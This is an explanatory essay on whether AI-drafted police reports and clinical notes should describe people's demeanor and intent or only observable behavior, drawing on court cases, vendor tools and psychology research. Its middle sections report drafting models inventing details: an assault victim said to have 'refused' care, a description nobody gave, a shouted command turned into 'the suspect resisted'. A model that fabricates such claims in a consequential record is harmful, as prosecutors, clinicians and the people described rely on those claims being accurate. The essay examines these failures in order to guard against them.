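# Should AI-written records describe demeanor and intent, or only observable behavior?

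## How AI writes records about people

Police officers, clinicians and social workers spend much of their working time writing about other people. Many now have a language model, a program that produces text by predicting likely next words, write the first draft. The result is often a consequential record, a document such as a police report or clinical note that others later use to make decisions about the person it describes.

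In November 2025, a federal judge in Chicago ruled on a suit by protesters and journalists over the force that immigration agents had used against them. A footnote in the opinion, Ellis (2025), *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, described body-camera video of an agent giving ChatGPT one brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asking it to compile a narrative for a report. If agents were producing their use-of-force reports this way, Judge Ellis wrote, that further undermined their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". Such reports depend on what the officer saw and thought at the time. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, called the episode "a nightmare scenario" in an interview for Lauer (2025), *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, because a sentence and a few pictures contain none of the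 officer's thinking, so the model may fabricate it. An appeals court vacated the judge's injunction in March 2026, after the plaintiffs had asked to drop the case, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026).

### What a record can contain

Another report in the same case, which nobody has linked to ChatGPT, illustrates the difference between describing demeanor and describing observable behavior. An agent wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile" before agents fired pepper balls and tear gas at them. Ellis found that the video showed the protesters simply standing there, at least thirty feet away.

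"The protesters stood thirty feet from the agents" is an observation, a statement of words, movements or sounds that a recording could confirm or refute. An observation can be false. For example, agents also reported that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them, but the video showed agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside. "Increasingly hostile" is a characterization, a word or phrase that sums up a person's manner, character or state of mind.

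Demeanor is how a person's manner strikes an observer. Judges describe it too, as when Ellis wrote that Gregory Bovino, a senior Border Patrol official, "appeared evasive" over three days of questioning under oath.

An intent attribution is a statement of what a person wanted or meant to do, and a single verb can be enough to make one. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an example from a research project at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers gave a model information about an assault, including that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, but did not give a reason. The model wrote that the victim had refused to go.

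The false positive rate is the share of people without a trait, such as anger, whom a person or program wrongly labels as having it. If software labels 30 out of 200 calm people as angry, its false positive rate for anger is 15 percent, regardless of how it labels people who are angry.

### From the encounter to the signed record

AI drafts a record from some input about the event. For police reports, the Federation of American Scientists memo describes three kinds of product, in which the officer either types in the facts, answers questions in a spoken interview with the system, or uploads a body-camera recording. In medicine and social care, the equivalent tool is often an ambient scribe, software that records a conversation and drafts a note from it. Typed input contains whatever the writer noticed and thought worth entering, including opinions. A recording can preserve details that nobody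 thought to note, but only if the microphone or camera picked them up.

Next, software turns the speech into text, which removes most of the speaker's demeanor. The transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the speaker shouted or mumbled it, and it omits a clenched fist or a turned back. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks of language models in policing in England and Wales, gives the loss of a victim's emotional tone as one example of what can go wrong when a model processes an interview.

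AI drafts can also leave out what someone said or include speech from the wrong source. A police captain told the COPS Office, the US Justice Department's community-policing office, that a draft report on a conversation between a victim and someone who spoke no English included only the victim's words. In Utah, an officer uploaded a recording with a film playing in the background, and the draft reportedly described the officer turning into a frog. That error is easy to notice, but dialogue from a crime drama might have produced a more believable error and done more harm.

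Some systems give the language model more than words. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast episode on these tools, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer described pipelines that convert video into images, detect objects in them, pull out names and locations, and extract "tonal expressions" before a language model writes anything. There, the language model receives another program's interpretation of the tone rather than the tone itself. Newer multimodal models can take in sound and images directly. Buyers therefore have to ask whether a drafting tool has any access to tone or gesture, because it depends on the product.

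AI tools that draft police reports differ in whether they use video as well as audio. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, runs a variant of ChatGPT on the audio and does not process the video, according to an investigation by the EFF, a digital-rights organization, based on public records and user manuals. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* also describes it as working from body-camera transcripts. Officers can add details to the transcript by narrating them during the event or afterwards, according to Axon's *Draft One*. Lauer reported that the companies' stated reason for staying with audio was that programs using visuals did not work well enough. However, Abel analyzes both audio and video, according to A&E, and Code Four starts from body-camera footage, according to a reseller's page, Carahsoft's *Law Enforcement AI Platform for Police Reports & Digital Evidence*.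 A system with access to video can detect that a person raised an arm, but it can only infer why.

The language model then writes the draft, following background instructions that each vendor does not disclose. A simple instruction, in Berghammer's example, tells the model that it is a police expert. The model can add things as it turns dialogue into a narrative. If an officer shouts "stop resisting", those words go into the transcript whether or not anyone is resisting, and a model that writes "the suspect resisted" has turned the shout into a fact about the suspect. The EFF similarly worries that a model might write "the subject made a threatening gesture" based on a guess from audio alone, or that a "yeah" that only means "I'm listening" could be reported as agreement. Models can also invent neutral details. Calder and colleagues recount that during a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary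 in England, a tool that drafts witness statements described a woman as of average height with brown hair, when nobody in the interview had described her.

Draft One leaves bracketed placeholders in its text where officers can add what the audio lacks. They can also just delete them. This editing step is where gesture and expression are supposed to get back into the record. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, told RTI International that AI cannot supply what an officer sees of nonverbal behavior, which he considers often more valuable than what people say, "especially when someone's lying". (Whether officers can in fact spot lies that way is a separate question.)

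By then, though, the officer has read the model's version of events. When recordings are uploaded, officers have no chance to write down their own experience before the generated text influences it, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also asked experienced officers to correct reports containing deliberate errors, and the officers missed many, including a knife wrongly placed in a suspect's hand. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI text, so working departments may do better.

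In Draft One, the officer signs the edited report by acknowledging that the tool generated it and that the officer has reviewed it and made the necessary edits. The officer then pastes the text into the department's own system, and the original draft disappears when the window closes. From then on, every word counts as the officer's, even if the AI chose it. Quinn's worst case is an officer who answers "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it" under cross-examination.

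People sometimes read police reports years after they were written. Prosecutors use them to decide on charges, insurers to assess liability, and investigators to examine misconduct complaints, and officers reread their own before testifying. Calder and colleagues write that in England and Wales, generated text can influence the decision to charge, defense lawyers' advice on how to plead, and the trial itself. Few of these readers could tell that a model had helped write a report. The ACLU, a US civil liberties organization, describes a study in which reviewers read 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, and identified the AI-assisted ones no better than chance. A reader who sees the word "agitated" in such a report cannot tell whether an officer perceived agitation or a model supplied the word.

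### How widely people use these tools

The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and each decides whether to adopt AI. Figures on AI report drafting are scattered, and many come from companies that sell it. Axon said officers had used Draft One for 100,000 incident reports in its first year, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. When the EFF asked the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, it found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from December 2024 to March 2025. Mark43, a software company with more than 300 public safety customers, says dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating its AI features, which include a report writer, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Carahsoft claims that more than 100 agencies use Code Four. In September 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police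 reports* (Jones, 2026) still described the Michigan departments with such tools as a "small but growing number".

Broader surveys give higher numbers but count any use of AI. PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026), a vendor's survey of 1,975 public safety workers, found that 22.8 percent had used AI to support operations. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83 percent of agencies had formally deployed at least one AI tool, but it covered only the agencies at an invitation-only roundtable of 13, co-hosted by Microsoft. Together, the available figures suggest that a minority of American agencies draft reports with AI and that the number is rising, but they can't be used to calculate a national share.

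Purchases are a poor guide to how police use AI. Police in Kennewick, Washington, had a contract that included Axon's AI features but had not switched them on, because they had not decided whether AI should write reports on arrests or only on less serious matters. Officers may also use AI tools that their department never bought. One participant at the National Policing Institute's roundtable said of officers using AI that "they may not be using it with anybody's approval". Such unapproved use could be how a sentence and some photographs end up in ChatGPT.

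The main selling point is saved time. Axon claims 2.2 million minutes saved across those 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each. But in a randomized trial of Draft One that Adams ran with Matthew Barter, a police lieutenant in Manchester, New Hampshire, the officers who used it saved no meaningful time, although about half believed they had. Barter explained to Proof News that "it's a lot less thinking to do", and that this feels like saving time. If he is right, departments may keep buying these tools even if they don't save time.

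Much of the police use in Britain is still in trials. Calder and colleagues list 15 policing tasks that language models could take on within five years, including witness statements and the case summaries sent to whoever decides on charges, and report that many are already being tested. A national center called PoliceAI opened in June 2026 with £75 million in government funding over three years to develop and test AI for the 43 police forces of England and Wales.

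AI transcription has spread faster in British social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used AI transcription tools, along with senior staff who buy and evaluate them. It found widespread piloting and adoption, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Almost all the social workers saw real benefits, and they took full responsibility for the output, but they differed a lot on how much checking it needed. The interviews help show how social workers use the tools, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the profession uses them, because all 39 social workers had already done so.

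In medicine, ambient AI scribes draft notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. Axon (2026) announced with its first-quarter results that Draft One, its tool for drafting police reports, is expanding into healthcare.

### Three candidate rules

Agencies already have some say over the wording of drafts. Axon, for instance, is building a feature that lets Draft One learn each agency's preferred terminology and formatting over time. Deciding what a model may write about a person's demeanor and intent is a bigger choice of the same kind, and there are three main possible rules. Suppose a man in a waiting room paces and raises his voice, and a nurse named Ortiz thinks he seems agitated.

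- Under the behavior-only rule, the model records observations, here the pacing and the raised voice, and leaves out all characterizations and intent attributions, its own or anyone else's, except in direct quotation.
- Under the attributed-judgment rule, the model never supplies a characterization itself but may record one as an attributed perception, that is, as the view of a named person next to the behavior it rests on: "Nurse Ortiz found him agitated; he was pacing and had raised his voice."
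- Under free characterization, the model may describe demeanor and intent in its own words, so it could write that the man was agitated and wanted to jump the queue.

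## Telling an observation from a judgment

Applying any of these rules, or checking whether a model has followed one, requires sorting sentences into observations and judgments. "Judgment" here covers both characterizations and attributions of intent. A single word often determines which category a sentence belongs to, so it helps to start by classifying words.

### Four kinds of words about people

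Semin and Fiedler (1988), in *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*, divided the words that people use about each other into four kinds. Psychologists call the scheme the linguistic category model. From most concrete to most abstract, the kinds are:

- Descriptive action verbs, such as "pushed". All the acts that such a verb covers have some physical feature in common. Kicking always involves a foot, for example.
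- Interpretive action verbs, such as "attacked". These also refer to an act with a beginning and an end, but two attacks may have no physical feature in common. The verbs usually imply approval or disapproval.
- State verbs, such as "hated". These refer to what someone thinks or feels.
- Adjectives, such as "aggressive". These describe what a person is like, rather than anything the person did.

*Language Bias in Child Welfare* (2022), a brief for researchers and policymakers, describes one event at four levels, from observation to judgment. At the first, a client tells clinic staff that he does not want to take a drug test. At the next, he "avoided" the test. Then he "dislikes treatment", and finally he "is noncompliant". Someone who reads only the last version doesn't learn that the issue was a drug test, or that he told staff he didn't want to take it.

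Semin and Fiedler gave 80 students short sentences, such as "S visits someone", using 72 words drawn from the four kinds. The students rated how easily anyone could verify each sentence, how likely it was to cause disagreement, how lasting a quality it expressed, and how much it revealed about the person and about the situation. They rated sentences with more abstract words as revealing less about the situation, expressing a more lasting quality, and being more likely to cause disagreement. They rated descriptive verbs the easiest to verify and state verbs, such as "hate", the hardest. State verbs were harder to verify even than adjectives, presumably because only the person who hates someone can confirm it.

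"He pushed the nurse" describes one event, while "he is aggressive" describes what he is like and may lead a reader to expect the same behavior from him next month.

English also makes it easy to judge. Semin and Fiedler searched a small dictionary for common words about dealings between people and found 846 adjectives, 322 interpretive verbs, 33 state verbs and 50 descriptive verbs. Only the descriptive verbs, 4 percent of the total, are plain description, though the count doesn't show how often people use each word. A writer who wants to stay concrete will often need a clause where a judgment takes one word.

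State verbs also affect where readers look for a cause. In earlier experiments, people who read "Bob helps Mike" looked for the cause in Bob, but people who read "Ted likes Paul" looked for it in Paul, whom they took to be likable. "Fear" is also a state verb, so "The officer feared him" may lead readers to assume that the man was frightening, even though it describes only the officer's mind. This is a good reason to put any attributed perception next to the behavior it rests on, so that readers can judge whether the perception was reasonable.

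### Who gets the abstract words

*Language use in intergroup contexts* (Maass, 1989) reports three experiments testing the linguistic intergroup bias. People described good behavior by their own group and bad behavior by another group more abstractly than they described bad behavior by their own group and good behavior by another. For example, someone might say that a friend "shoved someone" but call an outsider who did the same thing "violent."

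Expectation seems to explain people's use of abstract language better than loyalty to their own group does. In *Linguistic intergroup bias* (Maass, 1995), 151 northern and southern Italians described people from both regions. They used more abstract language for behavior that matched the regional stereotype, whether the behavior was good or bad. The same thing happened in a further experiment with 192 people, in which the researchers created the expectations. If this carries over to police work, an officer who arrives expecting trouble will be more likely to write "hostile" than one who doesn't, even if both see the same thing.

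Good intentions may not be enough to prevent this. Maass (1996), in *Implicit Versus Explicit Strategies of Out-Group Discrimination*, concluded that people can fairly easily avoid discriminating when they divide up rewards, but find it considerably harder to control how abstractly they write. That favors a rule about types of words, which a writer or a program can check, over a general instruction to be fair. But concrete wording may not change a prejudiced reader's mind. According to *An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions*, earlier research had not settled whether abstract or concrete words have more impact when they contradict the reader's beliefs.

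### Whether two observers would agree

Behavior analysts, who count what people do in order to change it, replace adjectives with operational definitions, which are descriptions of acts precise enough that different observers will record the same events. *Defining the Behavior*, a teacher-training page from Vanderbilt University's IRIS Center, requires a definition clear enough that anyone could walk into the classroom, without knowing the student, and identify whether the behavior occurred. The definition must be observable, measurable and "actively stated", meaning it describes what the student does rather than what the student fails to do.

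A teacher can replace "Kofi is disrespectful" with specific behaviors to watch for: eye rolling, crossed arms, or turning away from whoever is talking. "James tries to annoy the teacher" is also a judgment, because it describes James's intention, which nobody can see. In an interview, behavior analyst Mary-Austin Modic advises teachers to leave out "angry" unless the student said "I am angry". Project ACCESS's *Operational Definitions*, a fact sheet for Missouri schools, treats "refusal" and "non-compliance" as too broad to use until someone has defined them for the student.

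We can measure how often observers agree. Suppose Ana and Ben each watch the same 100 clips of police stops and mark whether each of two statements is true of the man in the clip.

| | "He stepped toward the officer" | "He was aggressive" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 37 | 10 |
| Only Ana says yes | 3 | 10 |
| Only Ben says yes | 3 | 10 |
| Both say no | 57 | 70 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 80% |
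| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Eighty percent agreement on "aggressive" sounds good, but most of it comes from clips in which nothing much happened. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Ana and Ben each call the man aggressive in 20 clips out of 100. If they were picking clips at random, both would say yes 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time and both would say no 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that this is the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is removed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.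 *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement in reading fractures, uses a common scale that it calls arbitrary, on which 0.38 is "fair" and 0.88 is "almost perfect". When Ana calls a man aggressive, Ben agrees only half the time.

High agreement between observers doesn't turn a judgment into an observation. *An Assessment Method for Identifying Acceptable and Effective Ways to Present Demands*, a study of an adult with dementia, defined "rude behavior" partly as statements that another person might perceive as rude, with examples such as swearing and eye rolling. Two trained observers agreed on when it began 96 percent of the time on average. They were consistent because they had learned the same definition. Two officers who share the same expectations about a neighborhood could be just as consistent about who is "hostile", and both could be wrong. High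 agreement is therefore a weak reason to accept a word, even though low agreement is a good reason to reject one.

### A test for any sentence

The word classes and the agreement standard reduce to three questions. Many sentences mix different kinds of claims, which need to be separated before applying the questions. For example, "He angrily threw the cup at the wall to scare her" contains an action, an emotion and a motive.

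1. Could a recording refute it? Imagine a well-placed camera and microphone. If some possible footage would show the claim to be false, it is an observation. Footage could show that he never threw the cup, but no footage could settle whether he was angry.
2. Who perceived it? If a recording could not refute the claim, it came from someone's perception, and the writer should be able to name that person. If nobody can, the model has supplied the judgment itself.
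3. Does it include a motive? Look for "to", "in order to", "tried to" and "attempted to", and for verbs that carry a purpose inside them, such as "refused" or "threatened". Whatever is left after removing the motive goes back to the first question.

The recording in the first question is imaginary, so a claim can count as an observation without real footage. Actual recordings are often poor, and Police1, a trade site for officers, warns that dim light, glare, fog and traffic noise can interfere with them. An officer who saw a man drop a bag behind a parked car can report that as an observation, even if the car blocked the camera.

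A camera can't record smell or touch, so the report should name the officer who noticed them, as in "Officer Hale smelled alcohol on his breath." "He appeared intoxicated" is a judgment, and a trainer quoted in Police Magazine gives it as an example of the conclusions officers should keep out of reports.

Naming the person who perceived something can express doubt about it. *Beyond Words* (Wilfand and Grubbs, 2026) compares a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second wording makes the pain sound slightly suspect rather than factual. Stronger verbs add to the doubt. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* reviewed 600 notes by 138 clinicians and found phrases that implied disbelief, such as "he insists" and "he claims". Attribution is fair only if the writer uses the same words for everyone in the record. Writing that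 the patient "reports" something while stating the doctor's account as fact favors the doctor.

### Hard cases

"Refused" is probably the word to watch most closely. It was the most common negative term in the 40,113 hospital notes that *Negative Patient Descriptors* examined, with 1,461 uses. To refuse, a person must receive an offer or instruction and then say no, and a recording could show that either didn't happen. But people use the word without either. *Older adults’ refusal speech act in cognitive assessment* reports that research on clinics has counted questioning a clinician's decisions, and not giving relevant answers, as refusal. A treatment that never happened can also look like a refused one, which is how the model in the Carnegie Mellon research came to write that an assault victim had refused medical care. *The Vaccine That Was Never Mentioned* recommends separate entries for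 vaccines that the patient declined, that the patient put off, that the clinic didn't have, and that the patient couldn't get to. In any record, the safe form is the offer followed by the reply: "The paramedic offered to take her to the hospital. She said her sister would drive her."

"Resisted" is harder to justify as an observation. People apply it to pulling an arm away, stiffening, going limp, and holding on to a railing, which have no physical feature in common, and the word implies that the person was trying to thwart the officer. A man whose arm is trapped under his body may look the same as one who is hiding it. The draft should describe the arm's position and any movement, and what the officer was doing to it at the time.

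"Lunged" is closer to description. Every lunge involves a sudden forward movement, so footage can refute the claim. But the word also suggests an attack, and a man who trips toward an officer moves in much the same way. Semin and Fiedler accepted that interpretation is a matter of degree, and that even plain verbs such as "kick" have negative connotations. "Took a fast step toward her with his right arm out" keeps everything the camera could show and leaves it to others to argue that it was an attack.

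"Shouted" counts as an observation. Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis* lists loudness among the measurable dimensions of behavior, and Semin and Fiedler picked "shout after" as one of their typical descriptive verbs. The writer still has to include any siren, distance or hearing loss that made shouting necessary. A program working from audio also has to allow for each speaker's distance from the microphone, because a man standing next to it will sound louder than one across the street.

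On its own, "complied" tells a reader almost nothing, though it looks harmless because it is positive. The dementia study made compliance observable by tying it to a specific instruction, which the person followed by picking up the pencil, touching the tip to the paper and making strokes. Without the instruction, a reader can't tell whether a man who "eventually complied" took two seconds or two minutes, or whether two officers were shouting different orders at him. Positive characterizations need the same treatment as negative ones. Focus group participants in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (Vanka, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) recommended leaving out "pleasant", partly because its absence from the next patient's note might suggest that the next patient was unpleasant. Similarly, if a model describes some people as "cooperative", readers may infer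 that the others were not.

### Two paragraphs rewritten

Here is an invented police paragraph, one sentence per row. Suppose that the footage supports everything in the right-hand column.

| Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Mr. Dunn was hostile when Officer Hale approached. | When Officer Hale walked up, Mr. Dunn shouted, "What do you want now?" |
| He refused to show his hands. | Hale told him twice to take his hands out of his pockets. He said, "It's cold," and kept them there. |
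| He then lunged at Hale, trying to grab her gun. | He took one fast step toward Hale with his right hand out. |
| He resisted handcuffing but eventually complied. | Hale took hold of his left wrist, and he pulled the arm to his chest. Hale told him to put his hands behind his back. He did so about ten seconds later. |

The rewrite is longer, and a reader might still conclude that Dunn was dangerous. It includes his explanation for keeping his hands in his pockets, which the word "refused" had left out. But it omits Hale's belief that he was going for her gun, which may be the reason for everything she did next. The behavior-only rule excludes that belief unless the draft can quote her, while the attributed-judgment rule allows the draft to add "Hale said she believed he was reaching for her gun" directly after the step.

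The clinical paragraph is invented too, and again the visit supports the right-hand column.

| Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Ms. Vega is a poor historian who claims 10/10 back pain. | Ms. Vega has back pain, which she rates 10/10. She first said it began on March 3, and later said March 10. |
| She was agitated and demanded oxycodone. | She stood up three times during the visit. She asked for oxycodone, which she said had helped before. |
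| She refused physical therapy and is noncompliant with her medication. | Dr. Lin offered physical therapy on weekday mornings. Ms. Vega said she could not leave work then. She said she had taken her tablets on four of the past seven days because she ran out. |
| She became pleasant and cooperative after counseling. | Dr. Lin explained the scan results. Ms. Vega said she would try naproxen. |

"Noncompliant" hid the fact that she had run out of tablets, a problem the clinic could fix. The request for oxycodone is deliberately paraphrased. Quotation marks would preserve the exact words, but those add nothing here, and participants in the study by Vanka and colleagues noted that quotation marks can come across as sarcastic or doubting.

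Neither rewrite is possible from the original paragraph alone. The word "agitated" doesn't show that someone stood up, and an ambient scribe that works from sound couldn't detect it. A model that turns "agitated" into "stood up three times" without a source has invented evidence, and the result is worse than the adjective because it looks like something a person saw. If the detail is missing, the model has to ask for it. *Language Bias in Child Welfare* describes how intake workers in California asked for a concrete description of the behavior when a caller used a loaded term such as "unfit parent". In the brief's invented example, a caller says that Bobby always comes to school "filthy". After two questions, the worker writes down that he wore the same clothes, with an oversized, torn and dirty jacket, several days in a row. Along with other reforms, this practice made agencies less likely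 to substantiate maltreatment reports about Black and Native American children, though nobody can tell how much of that came from the questions.

### Choosing which facts to report

A critic could accept all of this and still say that no description is neutral, because the writer chooses which details to include and in what order. A record might mention a shout but leave out the cold weather. "He shouted, and the officer pushed him" and "The officer pushed him, and he shouted" contain the same two observations, but they lead readers to blame different people.

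A report can convey a judgment even when it states only observable facts. The National Institute of Justice's *Attitudes of Reporting Officers Extracted From Incident Reports Can Affect Rape Case* (2024) describes a study of more than 5,600 police reports of rape from one large urban jurisdiction. The researchers singled out statements that signaled disbelief or blame, including that an officer "observed no bruises" and that "Juvenile has had sex in the past". Neither statement uses an adjective about character or attributes a motive, and a camera could have disproved the one about bruises. The researchers thought that a human reader would probably take such a statement as doubt about the victim unless the next sentence explained why the fact mattered. Reports on Black victims also tended to be shorter, and rules about wording can't correct for facts that an officer left out.

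A direct quotation can also convey a judgment. Wilfand and Grubbs discuss a sample chart, modeled on real ones, that quotes a patient with pain "all up in my arms and legs". A recording would confirm every word, but the chart's writers included the phrase to hint at the patient's race and class.

The three questions sort individual claims, but they don't show whether a paragraph is fair. Fairness also depends on which facts were selected, and that needs a separate check of the whole paragraph. Are the events in the order they happened? Does the draft include what the officer or clinician did just before the person reacted? Is it clear why each fact about someone's past or appearance matters? A reviewer with the recording can answer the first two of these.

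The distinction is still useful because observations give people specific claims to dispute. A judge watched the video and found that the immigration agents' claim that a cyclist threw a bike at them was false. The judge could dispute "increasingly hostile" by pointing out that the protesters were only standing there, but an agent could always reply that they had seemed hostile to him. Recording observations also helps expose misleading omissions. A reader who sees the shout in a report can check the previous ten seconds of footage and find the push, but wouldn't know where to look if the report only described him as hostile.

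## How well people and models read emotion and intent

Words such as "hostile" and "evasive" are usually guesses about someone's state of mind. The case for keeping a model from making these guesses depends largely on how often they are wrong. In studies, both people and machines misread emotion, intent and honesty far more often than the unqualified wording of a typical record suggests.

### What a scowl tells an observer

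People seem good at reading faces in photographs. Normal adults score about 80 percent on one standard set, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) asked whether people can rely on that skill outside the laboratory. They reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, separating how people move their faces during an emotion from what observers infer from a face.

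The most useful figures come from a meta-analysis that combined 76 studies of 4,487 people. In a typical experiment, researchers tried to provoke an emotion and recorded people's faces. People made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, and in 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion. This means that people in these experiments usually did not scowl when they were angry. Happiness is often hard to see too. In one field study, only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match produced the supposedly genuine smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and all 8 were interacting with other people at the time.

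A record writer who sees someone scowl has to work out whether that person is angry. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Barrett and colleagues couldn't say how often a scowl means something other than anger, because most studies didn't report the false positive rate, which is how often people scowl when they are not angry.

The chance that a scowling person is angry depends heavily on how often people who aren't angry scowl. In an invented example, 1,000 people pass through a waiting room, 100 of them are angry, and 22 of the angry people scowl. If 1 percent of the other 900 also scowl, that adds 9 people, and 71 percent of the scowling people are angry. If 5 percent do, that adds 45, and only 33 percent of the scowling people are angry.

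Scientists have also mistakenly read specific emotions into facial movements. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave infants a cookie, took it away, and interpreted the scowls that followed as anger. Some of the same researchers later concluded that these movements went with distress in general. Barrett and colleagues write that it would have been more correct to say that the babies were scowling.

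### Why posed photographs overstate accuracy

The high scores come from tests that differ from real life. The faces are usually exaggerated poses, and in early studies researchers picked them from several thousand candidates. Most of the people photographed weren't feeling anything in particular, so the "correct" answer is the emotion the researcher assigned to the pose.

The answer format can also raise scores. Most tests supply a short list of emotion words, so people can get the right answer by eliminating the others. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 87 experiments with more than 22,000 people, nearly all of which used posed faces and a list. When people judged faces from their own culture, they chose the expected word 72 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the emotion. In another study, where people from several countries came up with their own words, only about 25 to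 49 percent of the answers were the expected word or a synonym.

Observers also use what they know about the situation to judge emotion. People are more likely to see fear in a scowling face after reading a story about danger, and with other stories they see determination or puzzlement. Hearing "possible assault in progress" over the radio could similarly affect how an officer reads someone's face.

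### The case that faces reveal more

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, updated an earlier meta-analysis and found an average effect size of only .13 for the co-occurrence of an emotion and its full predicted expression. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), accepted their data but argued that the link is substantial, up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology.

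Both sides can be right, because whether faces and feelings are connected is a different question from how much a face reveals about one person on one occasion. Barrett and colleagues report an average correlation of .31 between the strength of an expression and a measure of the emotion. That is large compared with other links that psychologists study, and it is good evidence of a connection. But a record describes one person on one occasion, and a correlation of .31 means that the two measures share only about 10 percent of their variation (.31 squared). The other 90 percent is due to other things.

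Another reply is that researchers have been looking for the wrong expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyze 45,231 videos of people's reactions, collected across North America, Europe and Japan. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, twice the traditional six. Faces may therefore carry information that the older tests missed. However, a real pattern across many videos can still be too weak to detect in any single video.

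Context might make facial expressions more informative. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions. Raters judged the faces differently when they also saw the scenarios. Barrett and colleagues think that facial movements could become diagnostic of emotion if researchers measured them together with the person's body, history and surroundings.

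The best argument for letting a human witness record an impression is that the witness may know how the person normally behaves. A nurse who has looked after a man for a week knows how he usually talks, while a drafting tool may have only ten minutes of audio. The argument gives much less support to letting a model add an impression of its own.

### Reading intent from video

Intent is harder to study than emotion because researchers rarely know what someone in a video meant to do. But they can test whether viewers sometimes judge the intent behind the same behavior differently.

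In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcasts of violent contact in professional football. Viewers who watched in slow motion saw the actions as more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. On a scale from 0 to 100, viewers' ratings of how much time the gunman had to assess the situation were 55 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*. When the researchers simulated 1,000 juries from viewers' answers, 39 unanimously found an intent to kill at regular speed, and 150 did in slow motion.

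In four further experiments with 2,737 people, showing the video both at regular speed and in slow motion reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, according to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016). WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds* reported that prosecutors in one murder case had argued that jurors could not be biased because they saw both versions.

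Slow motion may affect experts' judgments of intent less. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, noted that the sports experiment in the 2016 study used one clip and non-expert viewers. They showed 60 soccer incidents to 80 elite English officials, who judged the contact deliberate 53.8 percent of the time in slow motion and 56.3 percent at normal speed, a difference that could easily be chance. Slow motion did make the officials harsher on the most serious fouls and more lenient on moderate ones. An earlier study of referees, *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, found that slow motion led to more severe penalties overall.

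Playback speed seems to affect judgments of intent, though not always in the same direction. Soccer's rule-makers tell officials to use slow motion only for facts, such as the point of contact, and normal speed for the intensity of an offense (quoted in Mather and Breivik). A police supervisor checking a draft against body-camera video could likewise slow the footage down to see where a hand was, but not to decide what the person was trying to do.

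### Reading honesty from demeanor

Research on lie detection gives little support to former deputy police chief Christian Quinn's view that nonverbal behavior is especially valuable when someone is lying. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, 24,483 people across 206 studies tried to tell lies from truths without aids or training. They were right 54 percent of the time, according to a summary in *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims. They recognized 47 percent of the lies and mistook 39 percent of the truths for lies.

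Those error rates produce more false suspicions when most people are honest. Suppose 1,000 people give statements and 100 of them lie. An interviewer would correctly suspect 47 liars and wrongly suspect 351 people who told the truth, so 88 percent of the people suspected would be honest.

Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others who might be expected to do better averaged 54.5 percent accuracy, against 53.3 percent for novices, according to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*. The likely reason is that liars show few visible signs of lying. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* concludes that decades of studies have not identified one reliable nonverbal cue to lying, and finds no scientific support for the idea that fleeting facial "micro-expressions" give liars away.

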